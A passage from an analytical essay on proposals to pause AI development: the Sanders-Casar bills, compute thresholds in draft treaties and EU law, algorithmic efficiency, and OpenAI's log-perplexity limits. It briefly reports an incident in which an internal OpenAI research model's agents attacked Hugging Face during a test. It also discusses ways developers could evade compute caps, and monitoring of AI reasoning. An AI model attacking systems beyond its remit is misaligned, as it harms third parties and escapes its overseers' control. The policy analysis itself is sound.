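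Unlike the moratorium, Anna's ban on the largest training runs would stop that record-breaking run at once. But it would do nothing for a town where a data centre that answers chatbot questions is raising electricity bills, whereas the moratorium would at least prevent that data centre from expanding.

The sponsors' other aims are visible in the laws that Congress would have to pass to end the moratorium. Those laws would have to ensure that:

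- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or the future of humanity;
- workers share in the gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them;
- new data centres don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, and receive no subsidies;
- affected communities can approve or reject each data centre, and the data centres create union jobs.

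One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. These conditions bind Congress less than they seem to, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

Only the first condition is about dangerous AI, and it applies to products before release. The model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so this kind of approval would not have covered it. The Secretary of Energy would also report every quarter on each data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise and wages, among other things, but not on training runs or what the models can do.

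The energy and local arguments for a pause would clearly still apply if there were only one developer. The bill's findings cite a Meta data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Its neighbours would be affected in the same way if Meta had no competitors. A lone developer might build fewer data centres, since several companies would no longer be training similar models, but each data centre would still need power and water. Local opposition had already led more than 100 US communities to enact their own moratoriums by March 2026, and 12 states were considering statewide ones.

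The bill's export ban does depend on a race. It would bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Sanders's office says this would "stop a global race" to eliminate jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. With a single developer there would be no such race, but the halt to construction would still have a purpose. In the real world, the ban would hinder countries that depend on American hardware, but a country with its own chips could carry on.

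Fist and Khan cite the proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of poorly thought-out policy, because it would slow AI research and also keep new computing power from helping the economy or solving social problems. This is a good objection to the ban as a way of controlling dangerous research, but a weaker objection to its local aims, since a data centre that does useful work can still raise its neighbours' bills.

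### Objections that don't need a rival

Any pause would delay AI's benefits, which is a serious objection even if nobody is racing. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a two-year pause moved a cure from 2032 to 2034, people would die in between whom the cure could have saved. The objection is stronger when there is only one developer, because nobody else would find the cure in the meantime.

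How much a pause would give up depends on what it stops. Fist and Khan argue that temporarily limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move people and chips to applying AI in other fields. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example. Their argument holds for a narrow pause like the one Ben wants, but not for a halt to all general-purpose AI development. It holds only partly for a halt to new data centres, because applied research needs them too.

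Kapoor and Narayanan have a different objection. They see AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and think governments should be reluctant to take extraordinary measures against it. For them a measure is more extraordinary the more it

- responds to harms that people expect rather than harms that have happened,
- restricts companies rather than the people who misuse their products, and
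- bypasses the ordinary process of making laws.

They would rather invest in resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. For example, governments could help hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws in their systems, and improve the screening of synthetic biology orders. Such defences help wherever an attack comes from. They also warn that restrictions tend to grow, as each new technology seems to require more of them.

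Part of their case depends on rivals. They argue that restricting AI gains only a few months, because adversaries can match frontier capabilities in that time and open-weight models are not far behind. If nobody could catch up with the lone developer, restricting that company would be enough. But their other arguments, about liberty, growing government powers and the value of resilience, would still apply.

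Thompson argues in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the essay Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, that AI is abnormal because new models can develop dangerous abilities that even their developers don't know about. The Hugging Face incident two months later somewhat supports his view. Kapoor and Narayanan were mainly discussing misuse, where restrictions on a company fall on someone other than the culprit. In July there was no malicious user. The company's own test did the damage, so restrictions on how companies run such tests would fall on the party responsible and would respond to a harm that had already happened. Still, better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, which fits the argument for resilience.

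### Losing to China, and whether there is a race to lose

The fear of losing to China is a reason not to pause only if there is a race. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's warning that after an American pause "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. With a single developer, this objection disappears, as does the worry that open-weight developers would use a pause to catch up. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, puts them three to six months behind the models that carried out the attack.

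Both objections matter because rivals exist. But Arbel and Tokson argue that the contest with China is not a race in the usual sense, because AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race. A country that gets ahead gains a temporary advantage, which it could make permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that when the leading country speeds up, it helps the country behind it, because knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the methods secret. But everyone could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much China gains from American models and methods also supports this argument. Finally, Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can create one, since each country sees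 the other's investments as a threat and responds by investing more.

Other critics suspect that the race is partly an excuse. Khlaaf says companies use it to win government favours and avoid scrutiny of the safety of military AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that AI technologists use the "pretense" of an arms race to discard established safety thresholds. If that is true, a company with no rivals might still cut safety work and find another excuse for it.

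The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, takes the opposite view. He sees two real and "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. The two views are closer than they look, because a contest without a finish line can still put people under pressure, and Arbel and Tokson accept that ordinary competition between companies would continue if governments stopped talking about a race. Their arguments are strong against the idea that the United States must win at any cost, but they don't show that an OpenAI executive with a release date feels no pressure.

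Recursive self-improvement could also undermine Arbel and Tokson's claim that leads are temporary, because a country whose AI built better AI might keep pulling away. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. But they wrote in May, before the acceleration that Amodei reported in September. That acceleration makes their prediction less reliable, although faster progress doesn't give anyone a lasting lead if rivals speed up as well.

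Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race, but they don't oppose slowing down. They list "measured pacing of frontier development" among the options that the race metaphor hides. They also consider it extraordinarily reckless to deploy a superintelligent system before anyone knows how to align it reliably. That objection would apply equally to a developer with no competitors.

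## Can a pause be defined by the computing power used in training?

Laws and draft treaties on frontier AI usually rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which they ban, license or monitor a run. Compute suits lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Compute also depends on specialised chips that officials can count.

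In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues prefer compute to tests of dangerous abilities because a test can miss a danger nobody thought of. They accept that compute measures risk only indirectly.

A compute threshold can define a halt to the largest training runs fairly precisely, but it can't hold capabilities steady for long, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same compute.

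### Estimating a run before it starts

Developers use a rule of thumb:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. The training algorithm then does about four more to work out how to change that parameter, or about six in total.

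For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a company has 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes about 17 days. An inspector could compare the estimate from the model's design with one based on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the 37 billion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the usual estimate for this model, while counting all 671 billion gives about 6 × 10²⁵, roughly 18 times as much. A law that didn't specify which parameters to count would leave room for either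 figure.

### The same run under different limits

Whether a pause would stop the example run depends on whose limit applies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ as an initial ceiling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these limits with those in two other plans, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre), which both require a licence for runs above 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷.

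Existing laws also use compute thresholds, but to impose duties on developers rather than stop them. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both use 10²⁶.

| Source of the limit | Training compute | What happens above it | The example run (6 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban | Forbidden, at six times the limit |
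| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Halt | Allowed |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties | Allowed, without the extra duties |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Transparency and safety duties | Allowed, and too small for these laws |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ | Licence, then ban | Allowed without a licence |

A company could go ahead with this run and truthfully say it was observing a pause at 10²⁵. A pause at 10²⁷ would not have stopped any training run publicly known by mid-2026, because the largest, for Grok 4, used about half that much.

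### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their main worry is that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents it, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement has three compute thresholds:

- **10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold.** Nobody may carry out a larger training run.
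- **10²³ FLOP, the Strict Post-training Threshold.** This limits post-training, which here includes any further training of models that existed before the agreement.
- **10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold.** For a run above this size, the developer must report its plans in advance, give officials access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. A technical body could allow some runs above the Strict Threshold, such as those for medical technology or self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models, so ChatGPT would still work but would not improve much.

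The separate limit on post-training is there because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight and cannot be recalled, but governments can try to prevent large modifications to them.

These definitions are much tighter than "more powerful than GPT-4". A training run includes any process that uses learning or search methods to optimise a model's parameters, so a developer can't escape the limit by calling its pretraining something else. It also can't gain by using less precise numbers, which let chips calculate faster, because it has to count either the operations it performed or the equivalent number at a standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

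The limits still leave a gap because they apply to each run, and the articles on training have no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could propose ten post-training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, for a total of 9 × 10²³. Inspectors could refuse, but the outcome would then depend on their judgement rather than on the compute limit.

The agreement also limits unmonitored hardware. A "covered chip cluster" is a set of AI chips, in one place or networked together, with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have 120 days to put all such clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors could check how the clusters were being used.

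Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because of how long it would take to break the rules with them. They estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which implies about ten weeks to reach 10²³. So although a small unmonitored cluster is a poor way to pretrain a forbidden model, someone could feasibly use one to post-train a downloaded model beyond the limit.

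### Why not choose a higher limit?

Scher and colleagues set their main limit slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in mid-2025. They argue that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, and that a low limit leaves some room for better training methods. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the major powers had to scrap existing warships.

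Al Ramiah and colleagues argue for 10²⁵ mostly on practical grounds. Existing policy already uses similar thresholds, and regulators could revise the number later. The plans with a ban at 10²⁷ also let a regulator decide case by case across the wide range between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷.

These two plans differ more than their shared number suggests, because they also cap processing speed at different levels. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at 10¹⁹ operations per second, and Aguirre sets it at 10²⁰. Even with perfectly efficient chips, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 19 months under the lower cap and about eight weeks under the higher one. Under the lower cap, a run would need at least three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

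High limits are also easier to enforce, because exceeding them quickly takes a large site, which is easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can usually detect a site with about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding it, but that as sites get smaller, they quickly become hard to tell from ordinary buildings. At the chip speed in the example, a site with 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, but even a site with 10,000 would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷.

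These are good reasons to expect governments to find a limit of 10²⁷ easier to accept and enforce. But no known training run has reached that limit, so it would cap future growth without stopping anything now, and calling it a pause would mislead people who expect something to stop.

### What counts towards the limit?

The formula gives the compute for one planned stage of training, usually pretraining. A legal limit also has to cover what developers do before and after that stage.

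The EU has gone furthest in writing such rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A recital to the Act, which guides its interpretation, includes in that total the compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another AI model). Suppose the developer in the example adds 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning and uses 2 × 10²⁴ to generate data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though no single stage does.

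Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the same developer could argue that generating data doesn't count, because it doesn't adjust any parameters. California's law explicitly adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run.

Distillation can give a small model abilities similar to a large one's with much less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the older BERT model's abilities with about 3% of the compute. Most published estimates count only the small model's training. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission also counts the original model's compute when it decides whether the smaller one is a general-purpose model.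 This closes a large loophole, but the rule is hard to apply to a company that secretly distils a rival's model and doesn't know how the rival trained it.

**Failed runs.** If a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the earlier computing clearly contributed to the final model. If the developer instead abandons the design and starts again, the failed run contributed only knowledge. Counting every failed run toward a cap would penalize developers for bad luck, but if none counted, developers would be tempted to label a run a failure and then reuse its weights. A reasonable rule would count any run whose weights or outputs end up in the final model. Scher and colleagues go somewhat further and also count large searches in which a developer trains many versions to find the best settings.

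The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unknown, the company can use a fallback value, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the example model, a third is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 20 times the post-training limit of Scher and colleagues. The one-third rule is sensible for deciding who has to write the documentation, but in a pause it would let companies keep improving models a great deal.

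The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, to help identify general-purpose models. It says this is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset, about 17 trillion tokens by the formula. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission had first proposed 10²². The threshold isn't decisive. A speech transcription model above 10²³ doesn't count as general-purpose, because it does only one narrow task, and a very versatile model below 10²³ might.

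The threshold for systemic risk is similarly flexible. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Scher and colleagues allow no such argument in their draft, under which anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

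The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but they set out how it will enforce the Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports.

### The main objection: better methods under a fixed limit

Developers can train a stronger model with the same number of operations if they find better algorithms or prepare better data, so models can keep improving under a fixed limit on compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that such improvements can raise performance without crossing the thresholds that trigger regulation.

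Researchers usually measure this progress by how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it directly by finding later models that match earlier ones with less training compute. This method gives a central estimate of a tenfold fall each year, but individual comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold.

Other estimates vary widely too:

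- Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes.
- Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* expects about twentyfold despite its title, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold. This is the most recent figure, from October 2026, but it gives most weight to the compute needed to run models rather than to train them.

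The differences between these rates compound quickly. The next table shows how much compute a developer using today's methods would need to match what a training run at the limit could achieve three years from now.

| Yearly improvement | Improvement over three years | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
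| 3-fold | 27-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 10³⁰ |
| 20-fold | 8,000-fold | 8 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10³⁰ |

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years even the strictest limit would permit the equivalent of a training run today that used more compute than GPT-4's and much better methods. If they become ten times as efficient each year, the same limit would by then permit the equivalent of a run today with twice the compute of Grok 4's.

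The faster rows may exaggerate what would happen during a pause, for two reasons. First, some methods help much more in large training runs. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from that period in small training runs and surveyed others, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. They attribute most of the rest to methods whose benefits grow with compute. In their experiments, according to Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

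If this pattern holds, part of the measured progress came from building bigger models, and a cap would prevent further gains of that kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate once training compute stops growing. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the strictest limit considered here, and had to extrapolate. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily.

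The other reason is that catching up is easier than getting ahead. MIRI estimates how quickly developers can reproduce abilities that some model already has. They can do this partly by distilling the stronger model, but distillation alone won't take them past it. Under a cap of 10²⁴, small models might therefore approach the best existing models quickly and then improve more slowly. That slowdown would do little to reassure someone who thinks the best existing models are already too dangerous to spread.

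A cap on training also leaves out inference, where longer reasoning can improve a model's answers. The model in the example does roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it uses about 100 times as much compute on the answer, but its training compute stays at 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the extra compute wouldn't count as training because it doesn't change the model's parameters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that governments may have to monitor inference if it can make permitted models dangerous, although large amounts of inference might need clusters that inspectors already watch.

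### Lower the limit, or limit the research?

One reply is to lower the threshold as methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to hold capability steady. If it became ten times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to 10²¹, which sixteen H100s can complete in less than a day. Enforcing a limit that low would require monitoring very small groups of chips, and eventually perhaps consumer computers. At the tenfold rate, a limit that started at 10²⁷ would fall to 10²⁴ over the same three years, so it would stay enforceable for longer but permit much stronger models throughout.

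Someone also has to decide when to lower the compute limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel, which would act when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier ones. This is a sensible way to choose the new limit, but it works only after someone has trained the more efficient model. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body lower the limit at once in an emergency. After 30 days, the change would lapse unless the United States and China both approved it.

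The EU's experience shows how slow updating a threshold can be. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The EU's threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models, so it should rise as the frontier moves, whereas the threshold for a pause should fall because a pause is meant to prevent a fixed level of danger. Copying the number from one law to the other would therefore be a mistake, even if both started at 10²⁵.

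The other reply is to slow the improvement in methods, but a compute limit alone probably wouldn't do this. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them with at most eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

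- training methods that significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
- ways to train across many scattered sites or evade the thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research division would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so nobody could legally use a newly discovered, better method in a large run. Smaller runs would be exempt from this rule, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, they gain least from new methods.

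The weak point is the distinction between general and specific research. Scher and colleagues would allow work on applications such as medical diagnosis, provided it doesn't advance general abilities. But the researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, so an official who reviewed their work in advance might well have approved it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

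Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it is necessary here. Their argument illustrates Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that restrictions tend to grow, since it starts with a limit on a few enormous training runs and ends with limits on what scientists may publish. Someone who wants a pause of a few months could reasonably leave out the research restrictions, but Barnett thinks governments would probably need some for anything longer.

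Restrictions on scientists would be much less effective if AI systems did the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance AI much by themselves, and for that reason their draft places few restrictions on inference. That reason is weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. A compute limit adopted now would still stop Anna's large training runs, but to address Ben's worry it would also have to restrict how companies use their existing models.

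## Can a pause be defined by what an AI system can do?

A compute limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. A capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which a rule begins to apply, avoids this problem because it is based on the dangerous ability itself. A law against models that can break into a hospital's network without human help would apply whether the developer used 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations, and whether the ability came from pretraining, post-training or a rival's model. It would not apply to an enormous model that only forecasts the weather.

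PYMNTS notes that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it. By then staff may be using the model, and a thief could copy its weights. A capability threshold therefore works best as a rule about what to do with a finished model. To prevent a company from training a dangerous model, lawmakers need either a reliable forecast of what it will be able to do or a limit set well below the dangerous level.

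### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress three weeks later. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced" AI development. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, distinguishes the ban from the pause, but readers soon conflated them. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, reproduces a post with more than 300,000 views saying that the Act would pause all AI development in the United States.

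The first summary, by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence in two parts. An AI system would count if it either

- shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or
- could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

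Read literally, the first part probably already covered the best models of late 2026. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that this term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, while superintelligence means AI that exceeds it. Because the definition includes "match", the ban would cover both. Even if Brockman exaggerated, Astra would be hard to exclude, because a model that equals people at programming, mathematics and translation arguably has a broad range of abilities, even if it can't do other things.

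Whether a model qualifies also depends on which humans it has to match. Leading models easily qualify when compared with a typical adult, but it is much less certain that they do when compared with the best specialist in each field. Sanders seemed to mean the stricter comparison when he described superintelligence, in a post on X, as a mind "smarter than any human".

The sponsors had narrowed the definition by the time they introduced the bill. Their second release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A model that only matches human performance no longer counts, and "most" is a higher bar than "a broad range". But applying this definition requires a list of domains, and someone who counts school subjects will get a different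 answer from someone who counts occupations.

The second part of the definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is closer to what people fear but even harder to test, because nobody can safely run the full experiment. Testers can measure a model's abilities in hacking, weapons design and persuasion separately, but someone then has to judge whether those abilities together would be enough to destroy or disempower humanity. The answer also depends on the world's defenses, since a model that could cripple today's power grids might fail against better-defended ones.

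In September, US President Trump directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would ban all AI.

### The bill's list of dangerous traits

The bill would also forbid systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text, which lists six such characteristics. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, inside a company or outside. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which is what Ben worries about. Others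 include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and being able to modify its own functions.

Reason argues that this list outlaws the models that frontier companies use today. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own release, which says current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR also estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. People could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but, as Reason points out, "automate" has no such qualifier.

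This objection is strong. Casar is right that the bill would not pause all AI systems, since a program that only reads X-rays has none of these traits. But nearly any good general-purpose model can deceive someone if a user asks it to play a bluffing game. The bill's defenders could reply that the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so companies might keep their models after altering them. That may work for some abilities, but it's hard to see how a developer could remove a model's ability to help with AI research without making it worse at ordinary programming.

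The penalties make the timing problem worse. They include up to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer who starts a large training run without knowing which abilities will appear might count as reckless if one of the six prohibited abilities does. If so, the safest course would be not to start, and the list of abilities would work as a broad halt to frontier training.

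### The temporary pause in the same bill

The pause on "advanced" AI uses a compute threshold. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a number the head of the new department would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules.

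The bill's capability rules go further than its pause in two respects. Under the pause, companies could apparently keep running advanced systems they had already released, but the prohibition on precursor traits covers possession and deployment, so it might force companies to switch those systems off. The prohibition would also cover a small distilled model that was good at hacking, even if it stayed far below 10²⁵ operations.

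A different problem is that the word "modify", read literally, would stop a developer from retraining a released model to make it safer. Roll Call reports that once the pause ended, firms would submit plans before developing a system and would need final approval before releasing it to the public.

Marcus, who supports an AI agency and would consider a temporary pause, opposed the bill as announced on 3 September. He thought a permanent ban by one country was too broad. He also thought the proposal was naive about how hard AI is to benchmark, which would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". He preferred Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would allow narrow tools to continue, along with systems that developers reasonably expect to stay well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. More capable systems could go ahead only if the developer showed an independent authority,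 with high assurance, that it could control them.

Aguirre's version doesn't need a definition of superintelligence, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. It still relies on forecasts, because "reasonably expected" applies to a model nobody has trained yet. But a wrong forecast matters less if the limit is well below the frontier, where testers already know roughly what models can do.

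Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both versions went to committees.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed two principles for shared standards on superintelligence. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

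The first principle would permit some AI that Sanders and Casar want to ban, because a system could outperform people in most domains and still be within the limit. OpenAI gives no figure for how far ahead is too far, and says society must decide.

For the second principle OpenAI does suggest a measure, log-perplexity, to be used alongside other tests. It shows how badly a model predicts text or code that it did not see in training, so lower is better. Suppose a model is reading a computer program one token at a time. It gave the correct next token a probability of 80%, and then gave the one after that only 20%. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign:

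log-perplexity = −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.2) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.92

Perplexity is e raised to that power, or 2.5 here. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI does not state which logarithm it uses. Assuming the natural logarithm, which is usual in machine learning, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.69, and a score of 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.14. (With base-2 logarithms they would be 1.99 and 1.69.) OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matches the scores to abilities in a post published by OpenAI:

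| Log-perplexity | Model | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | The model OpenAI gave open mathematical problems | Groundbreaking results, one after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities but does not know which |

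Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He also wants developers to have shared norms for testing such models, and for attacking the safety arguments made about them, by the time anyone uses one. He did not propose a number or a date for the first limit.

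He considers the matter urgent because of what happened in mathematics. He thinks AI could produce a similar surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

Log-perplexity has a large advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. If a company finds a better training method, its compute stays the same but its log-perplexity falls, so the company still gets closer to the limit. Mowshowitz reports that one METR employee, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. A developer can also measure log-perplexity repeatedly during pretraining and stop before reaching the limit. That partly solves the timing problem, although the developer still won't know what the model can do at that score.

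### Would a perplexity limit have worked in the past?

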